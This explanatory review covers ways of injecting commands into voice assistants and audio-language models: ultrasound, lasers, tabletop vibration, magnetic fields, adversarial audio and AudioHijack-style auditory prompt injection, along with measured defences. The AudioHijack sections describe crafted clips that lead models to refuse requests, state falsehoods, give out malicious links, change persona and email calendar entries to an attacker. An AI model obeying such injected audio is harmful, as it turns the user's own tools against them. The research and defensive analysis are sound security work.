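Zhang and colleagues tested the model by sending a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier to two common types of microphone, and found the 2 kHz tone in the output of both. They then compared recordings of the word "Hey" with the original. Ordinary playback had a distortion score of 3.1 and the ultrasonic version 7.6. Speech recognisers usually cope with scores below 8, so the ultrasonic version was distorted but probably still recognisable.

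### DolphinAttack and its range

The researchers tried the method on 16 kinds of device and seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana, and it worked on nearly all of them. Inaudible commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and operated the navigation system of an Audi. An Amazon Echo recognised the sentence "Open the back door". The researchers counted a recognition test as successful if the device transcribed every word correctly, so the Echo result does not mean that a door opened.

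The longest distance was 175 cm, to an iPhone 4s, and the Echo responded from up to 165 cm. An iPhone 5s, however, recognised commands from at most 7.5 cm, and an iPhone 6 Plus woke up at 2 cm but never recognised a full command. These differences come mainly from the microphones and amplifiers, which vary even between products that run the same assistant. Two iPhone SE units gave similar results, so an attacker could practise on a phone of the same model.

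The squared term also helps explain the short range. Each doubling of the distance at least halves the ultrasound's pressure, but the false voice depends on the square of that pressure, so it falls to a quarter or less. The main experiments used laboratory equipment that produced 125 decibels at 10 cm from the loudspeaker. A portable version, built from a phone and less than $3 of parts, had a range of 27 cm.

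Background noise also makes the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch obeyed "turn on airplane mode" every time at office noise levels, but 80% of the time in simulated café noise and 30% in street noise. The shorter "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time in street noise. A quiet living room therefore suits the attack, although the quiet also makes the assistant's reply easier to hear.

### From laboratory benches to a travel bag

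Turning up the power to extend the range can make the command audible to people nearby, because loudspeakers also distort sound at high power. LipRead, a system from 2018, divided the command's frequencies among an array of 61 speakers. If each speaker handles a band only 100 hertz wide, the difference tones its distortion creates are all below 100 hertz, where human hearing is poor. LipRead reached 7.62 metres. A later version of DolphinAttack with 40 speakers reached 19.8 metres against an iPhone X and 10 metres against an iPhone SE. Both needed signal generators and external power supplies that nobody could carry around unnoticed.

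Ning, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, built a device with a similar range that fits in a travel bag. They put a 3D-printed acoustic metamaterial in front of 12 small battery-powered speakers. The metamaterial has channels and cavities smaller than the wavelength of the sound, which let it block or strengthen chosen frequencies. It suppresses the audible leakage and concentrates the ultrasound into a beam.

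On 12 devices, including a fifth-generation Echo Dot and a Xiaomi smart speaker, commands succeeded 76% of the time at an average distance of 8.85 metres. Without the printed structure, the same equipment reached 2.72 metres. Background noise of 70 to 75 decibels, typical of a busy office or street, shortened the range by about a metre. In a very quiet room, a few of 42 volunteers aged 8 to 30 noticed a faint sound, but only within half a metre of the device.

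Ning and colleagues also attacked a phone from a building 8.5 metres away. But solid objects weaken their 40 kHz signal so much that walls, windows and curtains are serious obstacles. The attack would probably fail against a speaker behind a closed window.

### Ultrasound through a tabletop

An attacker can avoid obstacles in the air by sending the ultrasound through furniture. In SurfingAttack, published in 2020, a transmitter attached to a table sent vibrations through it to a phone lying on top. But the parts of a command arrive slightly out of step, because waves of different frequencies travel through a solid plate at different speeds. In a thin plate, the speed rises roughly with the square root of the frequency, so the 26 kHz part of the earlier example would travel about 4% faster than the 24 kHz part. The timing error grows with distance.

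*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the table's distortion in advance. Microphones on the hidden device pick up the thump when the victim puts a phone down, and small differences in when the sound reaches each microphone show how far away the phone is. A speech model then generates the command in an imitation of the owner's voice, altered to cancel the distortion. About five seconds of recorded speech was enough for the imitation.

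Across six smartphones, *SUAD* woke the assistant in a median of more than 89.8% of attempts, while SurfingAttack's median was no higher than 74%. Half of *SUAD*'s commands still worked at 113 to 158 cm, depending on the tabletop material, compared with 45 to 110 cm for SurfingAttack. Objects on the table made little difference, but its thickness mattered more. At the higher of two voltages, the success rate fell from 84% on a 10 mm wooden board to about 33% on a 20 mm one.

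Liu and colleagues' tests favoured the attacker in two ways. They trained the speech model on the same table materials they used in the tests, so its performance on an unfamiliar table is unknown. They also tested only phones, which lie flat against the surface. Smart speakers usually have their microphones on top, further from the table, and may be harder to reach this way.

### Laser light on the microphone opening

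Light can also change a microphone's output. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser in step with a voice recording and aimed it at the small opening above the microphone. They injected commands into devices running Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Facebook's Portal from up to about 110 metres away, much farther than any ultrasound attack has reached. The attack also worked through clear glass windows. They showed that a compromised assistant could expose connected products such as locks and cars.

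Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*, investigated why microphones respond to laser light. The microphone responds only to changes in brightness. When they interrupted a weak red laser about three times a second, a loudspeaker connected to the microphone clicked. They attribute the response mainly to the photoacoustic effect, in which a material absorbs light, warms, expands and creates a pressure wave proportional to how fast the brightness changes. They calculated that the direct pressure of light from a 100-milliwatt beam was about 43 decibels below the quietest sound their microphone could register.

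They also held a 450 °C soldering iron near the microphone, saw no response and concluded that heat was not the cause. That test rules out slow heating at most, because the photoacoustic effect works through very rapid heating.

Many newer speakers compare the signals from several microphones, so aiming a laser at one microphone no longer wakes them. Shi and colleagues aimed one laser at each microphone, with small timing differences between the beams to imitate a voice coming from a plausible direction. This worked on all 29 devices they tried, including eight smart speakers. One laser was enough for a Google Home Mini and a second-generation Echo Dot, while devices with six microphones needed at least four.

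On one six-microphone speaker, laser beams aimed at four neighbouring microphones were enough to inject a command, but beams aimed at four scattered ones only woke the speaker. The attack worked through transparent plastic up to 23.5 mm thick, and a drone could carry the lasers to about 2.5 metres from a speaker indoors. An infrared version was invisible, but aiming it required a special viewer.

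### Magnetic fields, cables and chargers

Electrical interference can put a command into the wiring without moving the microphone's membrane. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which radio interference on a phone's headphone cable carried voice commands. Other attacks use a magnetic field near the device, a wireless charger or the power line. A review by Liu and colleagues gives a range of less than 6 cm for magnetic attacks and 5 cm for a wireless-charger attack.

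The range is short partly because a small coil's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance beyond the coil's immediate surroundings. An attack that works at 5 cm would need a field about 8,000 times as strong to work at one metre, so the realistic danger is an altered charger or power adapter that somebody has persuaded the owner to use. A phone is a more likely target than a kitchen speaker, which normally stays plugged into the adapter it came with.

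### What each route needs

| Route | Longest reported distance | Path | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, laboratory set-up of 2017 | 1.75 m | Open air | Signal generator, amplifier, ultrasonic speaker |
| Ultrasound, large speaker arrays | 7.62 to 19.8 m | Open air | 40 to 61 speakers, external power supply |
| Ultrasound, metamaterial device | 8.85 m on average | Open air | 12 speakers and batteries in a bag |
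| Ultrasound through a tabletop | 1.58 m | The table the device stands on | Hidden transmitter and microphones |
| Single laser | About 110 m | Clear view of the microphone, including through glass | Laser and driver, more than $348 |
| Several lasers | About 2.5 m | Clear view of several microphones | Carefully aligned lasers |
| Magnetic field or wireless charger | Under 6 cm | Almost touching the device | Coil or altered charger |

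All these commands arrive silently, but the assistant usually replies aloud or lights up. Attackers can make the reply less noticeable by first telling the assistant to lower its volume, as Ning and colleagues did with the metamaterial device. To check whether a command had worked, they told the phone to turn on its Wi-Fi hotspot and looked for the network. A typical smart speaker has no hotspot, so an attacker would have to watch for a light or a moving lock.

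These complications matter less to a burglar, because an empty house is quiet and nobody is there to hear the assistant's reply. If the windows are closed, though, only the laser, of these methods, works from outside, and only if the smart speaker is visible. A spoken code on the lock would still stop a burglar who doesn't know it. A voice profile might too, although synthetic speech can sometimes defeat one.

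### Changing the microphone

The most direct remedy is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. Attacks worked poorly against the iPhone 6 Plus, which suggests that this is feasible in an ordinary product. A maker could also add a circuit before the filter that detects an ultrasonic carrier, recovers the hidden voice from it and subtracts that voice from the signal. Owners cannot make either change to a speaker they already have, because the microphone and amplifier usually sit in sealed chips.

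To block lasers, some phone makers have put a bend in the sound channel, since sound turns corners more easily than light. Shi and colleagues still got commands through, probably because light reflected off the channel walls and also created sound there. They recommend combining the bend with a light-absorbing lining and a coloured filter over the membrane. In their tests, plastic sheets in six of 12 colours stopped a blue laser completely, including green, orange and dark red. An attacker could switch to a laser of another colour, so a black filter is safer than a coloured one.

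### Traces of the squared term

A demodulated command, which the microphone has recovered from ultrasound, differs from real speech because it contains the distorted copy ½v²(t). In the tone example, the false signal rises to 1.25 on one side of zero but falls only to −0.75 on the other, while a real tone is symmetrical. Squaring a voice also adds energy at very low frequencies, where speech has little. An attacker can weaken these traces by varying the carrier's loudness less. If the loudness varies by a fraction m of the full amount, the 2 kHz tone has only m/4 the strength of the 1 kHz tone. But the command also falls to m times its former strength, which shortens the attack's range.

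Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten recordings and tested it on 14 others, seven genuine and seven ultrasonic. It sorted all 14 correctly, but with only seven attacks in the test, the true detection rate could be as low as 65%. In later work on the metamaterial device, Ning and colleagues retested LipRead's detector on nine phones in a quiet laboratory. It was right more than 90% of the time on five phones but less than 63.3% of the time on the other four, because microphones differ in how they distort sound.

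A speaker manufacturer could avoid much of this problem by tuning the detector to its own hardware. Only the manufacturer can install one on most smart speakers, since the main brands don't give outside software access to the audio. But this detector would not necessarily catch a laser attack, because the laser's brightness follows the voice directly and the attack doesn't depend on the squared term.

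### Comparing several microphones

Sound at 1 kHz has a wavelength of about 34 cm and bends easily around a smart speaker. At 25 kHz the wavelength is 1.4 cm, so the speaker's body casts an acoustic shadow. Ultrasound therefore reaches the microphones on the far side much more weakly, while a voice reaches all of them at similar strength. EarArray, a defence published in 2021, uses these differences between microphones to detect inaudible commands.

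The same comparison also detects a single laser, because the beam reaches only one microphone. Shi and colleagues got past this check with an array of lasers, but the attacker had to hit another small opening for each extra microphone. The longest reported distance is about 2.5 metres for several beams and 110 metres for one, though the two teams used different equipment.

### Jamming the attack

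Liu and colleagues also propose a defence in which the phone's own speaker continuously plays a quiet, high-pitched 18 kHz signal that speech recognition ignores. When an ultrasonic attack arrives, the microphone's squared term mixes this signal with the attacker's carrier, producing interference that garbles the command. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts by three kinds of attack from 50 cm away, and normal spoken commands still worked.

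Children might hear the jamming, since Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz in their own attack because children can hear them. The jamming may also be less effective against higher carrier frequencies. Mixing an 18 kHz signal with a 21 kHz carrier produces interference around 3 kHz, in the middle of the speech band, but mixing it with a 40 kHz carrier produces interference around 22 kHz, which the filter removes. Liu and colleagues report success above 98% at every carrier frequency they tried, but they do not report results against the 40 kHz metamaterial device.

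### A printed cover for the microphone

*MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over a microphone and uses metamaterials for defence. Three small cavities of different depths absorb ultrasound between 16 and 40 kHz and let through less than 15% of it. If that figure refers to sound pressure, the false command falls to about 2% of its strength, because it depends on the square of the pressure. A coiled channel also strengthens sounds between 2 and 4 kHz to disrupt audible recordings crafted to mislead the speech model.

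They tested the cover on five phones and four smart speakers, with 30 attempts per attack. It blocked every ultrasonic command at the longest distances reported in earlier studies, from 3.7 to 19.8 metres. However, the 19.8-metre record came from an iPhone X, and many devices would probably not respond at that distance even without the cover. The tests at half a metre are more informative, and the cover blocked more than 93% of those attempts.

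The evidence on lasers is weaker. The researchers shone a 60-milliwatt laser pointer at the cover from five angles, and a light sensor behind it detected nothing, but they did not inject a command. Shi and colleagues needed more than 400 milliwatts for their attacks, and found that plastics produce sound when a varying laser beam hits them. A resin cover might therefore block the light but still transmit some of the command as sound.

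Devices fitted with the cover still recognised all the test requests, for the weather, music and an open door, from synthetic voices and 20 volunteers. But the room was quiet, at about 43 decibels, and three short, common requests are easy to recognise. The cover strengthens part of the speech band, which could matter more for a long dictated message or a soft voice across a noisy kitchen. The tests did not include these conditions. The cover may also disable features that use ultrasound to detect people or gestures, and it does not protect against electromagnetic interference. A speaker with several microphones needs several covers.

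### Which current speakers researchers have retested

The evidence is strongest for the fifth-generation Echo Dot. The metamaterial attack controlled it in 2025, so a mainstream Amazon speaker still turned ultrasound into commands eight years after DolphinAttack. The same study included Xiaomi's Xiaoai Play 2. The MetaGuardian tests used both speakers, as well as an Apple HomePod mini and Huawei's AI Speaker 2e, but mainly to measure the cover's effect, so they provide less evidence of how exposed each speaker is without one.

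The evidence on lasers covers older products. Among speakers from the best-known brands, Shi and colleagues tested the first HomePod, the Google Home Mini and the second-generation Echo Dot. In their tests, three devices from the earlier *Light Commands* experiments needed more than 400 milliwatts, which they take as a sign that manufacturers had strengthened them. Shi and colleagues also drove the lasers differently, which could explain some of the increase over the earlier experiments. None of these studies tested laser commands on a fifth-generation Echo Dot or a HomePod mini.

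## How sound is crafted to mislead speech and audio models

An attacker can give a voice assistant a command without people in the room noticing, even without ultrasound or a laser. They can shape an ordinary sound into an adversarial example, which the microphone records correctly but the model misinterprets.

### A chosen text from a nearly unchanged sound

The attacker starts with a recording x, such as a few seconds of music, and picks a text t for the model to output, such as a command. They then look for a change δ that makes the text as likely as possible while no sample of the recording moves by more than a limit ε. The model builds a text piece by piece, and each piece's probability depends on the ones before it, so the attacker minimises

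L = −(1/n) · Σ log Pr(tᵢ | x + δ, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of pieces. Every piece has to come out right. If the model gave each of five words a 90% probability, the whole command would appear only 59% of the time.

Attackers search for a misleading sound by following the model's gradient, as they do for pictures. Four seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second gives them 64,000 numbers to adjust. In a linear model, a change chosen this way would shift the output √64,000, or about 250, times as much as random noise of the same size.

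### From noise to songs

Early researchers were willing to change how a command sounded. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, wanted commands that phones would recognise but people would take for noise. Speech recognisers of the time cut sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds and summarised the main frequencies of each frame in a few numbers. Many different sounds produce the same numbers. The researchers reduced a spoken command to these numbers and rebuilt a sound from them, which removed details that people rely on to understand speech.

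The researchers played the commands from about three metres away to two phones running Google's recogniser. The phones understood 60% of the rebuilt commands and 85% of the normal ones, while paid listeners understood 41% and 81%. Results varied widely by phrase. The phones recognised the rebuilt "OK Google" 95% of the time and listeners understood it 22% of the time, but 94% of listeners understood the rebuilt "call 911". The researchers had judged that 911 clip unintelligible, and they warn that people who already know what a clip contains are poor judges of whether others can understand it.

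Their white-box attack, which targeted the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx, worked much better. Each speech sound normally lasts about a dozen frames, but Sphinx needs only a few, so the researchers used about four. Listeners understood the meaning of the command in one of 377 attempts.

In 2018, Carlini and David Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source neural network for speech recognition. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* reports that adding imperceptible noise could make a recogniser produce any output the attacker wanted. According to *Subliminal Messages*, hiding a command in music took a distortion of −20 decibels, about a tenth of the music's amplitude.

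In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands such as "open the front door" in songs. They combined 12 commands with 26 songs to make more than 200 altered files for Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, which decoded every word of the hidden commands. None of the 204 survey participants could identify a command.

### Why the files failed when played aloud

A file reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it. A sound played in a room reaches the model as

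h ∗ (x + δ) + n

where h describes how the loudspeaker, room and microphone colour the sound and add echoes, ∗ is the operation that applies those echoes, and n is background noise. The attacker has tuned δ for a model that receives it with no echo and no noise.

Echoes cause much of the distortion that stops crafted audio from misleading a model when a loudspeaker plays it in a room. A 4,000-hertz tone has a wavelength of about 8.6 cm, so a reflection that travels 4.3 cm further than the direct sound arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels it. Moving the loudspeaker a few centimetres changes which frequencies cancel. Recognisers can still understand ordinary speech because they learn from recordings made in many rooms, but small distortions can stop a finely tuned change from working. The model may also start its frames at a different point in the clip, which can disrupt the change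 too.

When Carlini and colleagues played their 2016 commands through a loudspeaker, Sphinx could not transcribe them. The search had produced spikes too sharp for the loudspeaker's membrane to reproduce. The researchers penalised such spikes, then repeatedly played the sound, recorded it and corrected for the difference between the two. One command took 32 hours to make. Sphinx then recognised it in 82 of 100 attempts from half a metre, in a room with almost no background noise and through the same loudspeaker they had used to tune it.

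Yuan and colleagues report that the DeepSpeech attack did not work when played through the air. To make their own songs work in a real room, they added random noise during the search, much as patch designers vary lighting and angle. They played two commands to an iPhone 1.5 metres away and passed the recordings to Kaldi, which decoded 60% to 96% of the words, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. One wrong word can spoil a command, so the share of commands decoded in full was probably lower.

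The songs also had to change much more to work when played aloud. The changes carried between 1.4% and 4% of the song's power in the versions that Yuan's team fed in as files, and about 70% in the versions for playing aloud. About 65% of listeners found the versions for playing aloud abnormal, but many blamed the loudspeaker, and nobody recognised a command.

Some songs also fooled iFLYTEK, a commercial Chinese speech recogniser whose inner workings the researchers did not know. It transcribed "open the door" from a video soundtrack played half a metre away and from a radio tuned to the researchers' own broadcast. None of the songs they tried worked on DeepSpeech.

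### When a recording can give orders

An audio-language model takes in sound directly, without the separate speech recogniser that older assistants use. It converts the sound into the same kind of internal numbers as text and processes both in one sequence. Users may ask it to summarise a recording, name a song or carry out a spoken request, so audio input can be either material to analyse or instructions to follow, and nothing in the sequence reliably distinguishes the two. Assistants that read messages have the same problem with hidden text.

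Even plain speech can mislead these models. In one example from *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a woman in a recording asks whether a car horn just sounded, although none did. When asked when the horn appeared, a model answered that it lasted from 0:08 to 0:12. When a typed question falsely implied that a recording contained a sound that would suit it, the model Audio Flamingo 3 accepted the claim 15.63% of the time. With the false claim spoken in the audio, the rate rose to 67.05%, and for Qwen2.5-Omni it rose from 28.32% to 94.57%. A home assistant that reports breaking glass or a crying baby could make the same mistake if someone on television mentioned either sound.

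### AudioHijack

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, a method for an attacker who can alter only the recording and never learns what the victim asks the assistant to do with it. For example, the victim might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify music from a video when the file already contains the attack. The team presented the method at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

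The researchers adjusted the sound of the clip until the model's most likely reply began with words they had chosen, such as an agreement to download a file. The altered clip contains no hidden spoken sentence. A language model generates each piece of a reply based on the pieces before it, so once it has agreed to download the file, it usually goes on to call the download tool.

Some audio-language models replace each snippet of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the same entry nearest, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker which changes would help. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the gradient from a weighted blend of entries, while still running the model with a single entry for each snippet.

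Because an attacker can't know what the user will ask, they trained each clip on 100 different user instructions and tested it on 100 others. They also rewarded clips that drew more of the model's attention, the weight it gives each part of its input when generating its reply. In tests on the model Voxtral-Mini, clips trained on a single instruction succeeded with new ones in 18% to 65% of cases, while clips trained on many succeeded in more than 77%.

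The changes take the form of an echo. An echo adds delayed, weaker copies of a sound to the original, and a short list of numbers, h, can describe the delays and strengths. The researchers cut each clip into pieces of about 0.2 seconds, gave each piece its own h, and started from the echo of a room, h₀. The search then minimised

L_adv + α · ‖x̂ − x ∗ h₀‖ + β · max(κ − W, 0)

Here x̂ is the altered clip and L_adv is the loss for the chosen reply. The middle term keeps the clip close to a version of the original with natural echo. The last term applies only when W, the attention on the clip, is below a floor κ. α and β weight the last two terms.

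### What the attack achieved

The team tested 13 openly available models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming that the audio was empty or unreadable, refusing the user's request, stating falsehoods, giving out malicious links, adopting a different persona and misusing tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%.

Both ends of that range come from tool misuse, which Chen and colleagues could test on only three models. The tools could search the web, download a file, read a calendar and send email. The 96% was for a web search the user had not requested, and the 79% was for a two-step attack in which the model read the calendar and emailed the entries to the attacker. The two-step attack succeeded least often on Voxtral-Mini, at 59%, because that model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. None of the tools controlled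 a home device, but the same confirmation step would suit a smart lock.

For the other five misbehaviours, averages across all 13 models were 84% to 94%. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. Its list has only 1,000 sound entries, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models, which probably gives the attacker fewer ways to steer it.

A clip of about ten seconds was long enough for most attacks. In longer recordings, the rest of the audio can weaken the effect of the altered part. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording made the smallest model respond that it could not process the audio in 97% of trials. In a ten-minute recording, altering 15 seconds produced this response in 58% of trials, and altering 30 seconds produced it in 89%. Preparing the clips took between 32 and 107 minutes on two data-centre graphics processors.

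The researchers then sent clips to three commercial voice agents, one hosted by Microsoft Azure and two by Mistral AI:

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot process the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States falsehoods | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives out a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
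| Changes persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers made the clips for the first two agents on openly available versions of the same models, so those columns show little about unfamiliar systems. Voxtral Small is a harder test because its language model is different from the smaller model's and much larger, though both use the same audio encoder, the part that turns sound into internal numbers. Success rates fell for every misbehaviour. Malicious links, which the model has to reproduce exactly, had the largest proportional drop, from 52% to 14%.

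These percentages also favour the attacker, because the team sent only clips that had already worked on its own copies. The team also defined the agents' tools itself. Microsoft made a related point in its reply. It described the tests as direct interactions with the model and said that developers can add further layers of protection to their applications. AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026) quotes the reply from IEEE Spectrum's article.

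### Audible echoes, tested as files

Some press reports described a different attack. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* reported that the sounds could hijack a smart speaker. *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją*, in the Polish national newspaper Rzeczpospolita, referred to malicious frequencies that humans cannot hear. *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also mentioned smart speakers.

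AudioHijack alters frequencies that people can hear and doesn't use ultrasound. Listeners hear the whole clip with what sounds like a room's natural echo, but they may not notice that the echo carries an attack. CyberInsider's description of the changes as nearly imperceptible was more accurate than calling them ultrasonic. *Sirens' Whisper*, by Ling, Hu and colleagues, does use near-ultrasound against speech-driven language models, which may have added to the confusion about AudioHijack.

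The evidence that people would not notice is also indirect, because Chen and colleagues did not test human listeners. They compared the altered sound with an echoing version of the original and calculated that the differences carried about 0.1% of the sound's power. Altered speech scored 3.16 on a quality scale that runs to about 4.5. Because the original in these comparisons also had the echo, the figures leave out the effect of the echo itself. Someone who knew the original song might notice that it now seemed to come from a larger room.

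The team supplied every clip as a file or through a provider's programming interface, and did not play any through a loudspeaker or test a smart speaker. A real room would add its own echo to the crafted one, and AudioHijack's training did not account for that. Meng Chen, the lead researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers had injected the audio into a live voice chat in newer, unpublished work. In the same article, Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, warned that compression and other processing could degrade the signal.

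For a household, the published result therefore applies mainly to recordings that someone gives an assistant to process, such as a forwarded voice note or a downloaded video. It does not include a success rate for a song playing near a smart speaker while it is listening.

The attacker also needs the internal parameters of the target or a closely related model. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) noted that earlier hidden-command attacks similarly depended on one specific model. Chen said that closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, are much harder to attack but often contain open components such as audio encoders.

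In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) used one reusable change to audio to steer the replies of Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, across different recordings and speakers. They did not need access to its language model. A company that keeps its language model secret but uses a public encoder may therefore be less protected than it expects. The team tested only one open model, so how well the method would work on commercial products is unknown.

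### Noise played aloud

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland tested sound played through the air. They presented the work at the EACL language-technology conference in March 2026. They created short bursts of noise that made Qwen2-Audio output a chosen text, either the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" alone or the phrase followed by an order to delete calendar events or send money.

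The noises worked every time when fed to the model as files of two or four seconds. The researchers then played them on a laptop, recorded them with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise made without any preparation for the room never worked, and training it to withstand time shifts, with or without added noise, did not help. Success rose to 70% when training combined time shifts with the removal of random frequency bands, and to 100% when it also included added noise.

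The 100% success rate needs some caution because it comes from ten runs of the model, and Sadasivan and colleagues don't give the distance between laptop and phone. They counted a run as a success if the model's output contained the chosen text. As they acknowledge, the test had no wake-word detector and could not move any money. They also had full access to the model, and a four-second burst of noise is easier to notice than a slight echo in a song. The experiment still shows that a crafted sound can control what an audio-language model writes after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a phone's microphone.

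A different noise interfered with the user's own speech. The researchers designed it by attacking only the encoder, so that the encoder represented speech with the noise as differently as possible from clean speech. When they added the noise to the files of 2,000 speech clips, the word error rate, measured against the model's transcripts of the clean clips, was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for random noise of similar strength. In one case, with the noise played aloud beside the speech, the model transcribed "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" as "Peter, look at the front of this dino". An attacker could use such noise to stop a resident from calling for help through a smart speaker, though a loud radio might do the same.

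### Which defences held up

Telling a model to be careful had little effect on either attack. The noise that produced "Hey Qwen" still worked every time after Sadasivan and colleagues told the model to ignore background noise. Chen and colleagues explained AudioHijack to Voxtral-Mini, with examples, and told it to ignore injected instructions. The attack's success rate fell by less than 0.07 in every category except refusals and malicious links.

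Asking the model to check its own reply worked slightly better, flagging 28% of attacks and wrongly flagging 4% of ordinary replies. This check rarely caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or reply that it could not process the audio, since those replies look like ordinary failures. Overtly malicious replies were easier to catch.

Processing the sound before it reached the model stopped the noise attack when the noise was played through the air. Raising or lowering the recording's sampling rate by a fifth cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, as did compressing the audio with EnCodec, a neural network. The same processing was less effective against the original files, which still worked after either change in sampling rate. The researchers expect that an attacker who knew about the processing could train the noise to survive it, as they themselves had trained it to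 survive time shifts.

AudioHijack's echoes were harder to expose this way. Chen's team distorted each clip in four ways, including resampling and filtering, and looked for unusually large changes in the model's output. All four tests scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A test that hid some of the sound entries from the model scored between 0.71 and 0.85, but it still misclassified at least a fifth of clips when the researchers balanced missed attacks against false alarms.

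AudioHijack draws a model's attention away from the user's request and towards the clip. The best detector was a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the difference in attention between the two. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers lowered the attention floor κ from 0.015 to 0.01 to imitate an attacker who knew about the detector, it caught 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 0.10.

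Only a company that runs the model can install this detector, because it needs access to the model's attention weights. The detector also wrongly flagged about 2% of clean clips, if the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered ones. At that rate, a household that made 50 requests a day would see about one false alarm a day, so the assistant would do better to ask for confirmation of flagged requests than to refuse them.

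## Why voice assistants obey the wrong speaker

An attacker can often use an ordinary voice instead of a specially crafted sound. The wake word activates a voice assistant but doesn't identify the speaker. Makers train the detector to respond to the phrase from people of any age or accent, including from across a room, so it also responds to a stranger or a television.

### Televisions, telephones and letterboxes

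In April 2017, Burger King broadcast an American television advertisement in which an actor said "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers in viewers' homes responded by reading out Wikipedia's article on the burger. Pranksters had edited the article, so the speakers were exposed to false data as well as a false command. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement, but the block did not cover the altered versions that Burger King then aired, which triggered the speakers again.

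Smart speakers also start by accident. In 2020, Daniel Dubois and colleagues at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played 134 hours of television programmes twice near popular smart speakers and counted how often the speakers started without a wake word. The worst cases reached 0.95 false starts an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words spoken. At that rate, a speaker near a television that is on for four hours a day would start by mistake nearly four times a day. Few of these starts would lead to an action, because the dialogue that follows is seldom a command. The main harm is to privacy, since the speaker may send a recording to its maker.

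Someone outside can deliberately call a command through a letterbox or an open window, and may not even need to come to the house. *Why does a smart lock need a PIN in Google Home?*, by the lock maker Tedee, describes a hypothetical person who phones the house, reaches an answering machine that plays messages aloud, and asks a nearby Google speaker to unlock the door. Tedee admits that the case may seem exaggerated, but the equipment behaves normally at every step.

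### Speakers that follow their own sound

A smart speaker's loudspeaker sits a few centimetres from its microphones, so the device can respond to a command in the audio it plays. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) called this a self-issued command in *Alexa versus Alexa* and tested it on a third-generation Amazon Echo Dot.

Esposito's doctoral thesis, *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (2023), divides self-issued command attacks into six stages. The attacker studies the target device, then prepares commands in a synthetic voice and tests which ones the device recognises. Next, the attacker gains a way to play audio on the victim's speaker. The speaker then plays a command and acts on it. The attacker tries to keep control, and finally uses it to steal information, spend money or operate devices in the home.

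An attacker could gain a foothold by connecting a phone to the Echo over Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds and needed no code. The phone could then reconnect at any time without pairing again. Alternatively, the attacker could use a radio station they controlled. It could reach many speakers at once, but each victim had to open it through a malicious outside app, called a skill on Alexa.

The team reported three vulnerabilities:

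- **Self-issue.** After detecting the wake word, the Echo lowered the volume of Bluetooth or radio audio but didn't stop it, so the rest of the command still reached the microphones.
- **Full volume.** The lower volume spoiled long commands. A particular command sent over Bluetooth stopped the Echo from lowering the volume for the rest of the stream.
- **Break tag chain.** Amazon limited silent pauses in a skill's speech to ten seconds, but a skill could string pauses together and stay open, apparently idle, for more than an hour.

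Without the full-volume fault, the researchers never managed to dial a phone number. With it, their best synthetic voice succeeded nearly every time when at least two objects stood within 8 cm of the Echo and reflected the sound back. Across commands, they report 99% success in that position and more than 50% on average elsewhere. Most of the 18 Echo owners they surveyed kept theirs in a spot like that.

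With the fault active, Esposito and colleagues switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called a phone number in 11 of 15, changed a calendar in eight of nine and bought something on Amazon in all five. The Echo sometimes asked for confirmation, but a recorded "yes" about six seconds later was enough. They list unlocking a front door among the possible harms, but lights were the only home devices they tested.

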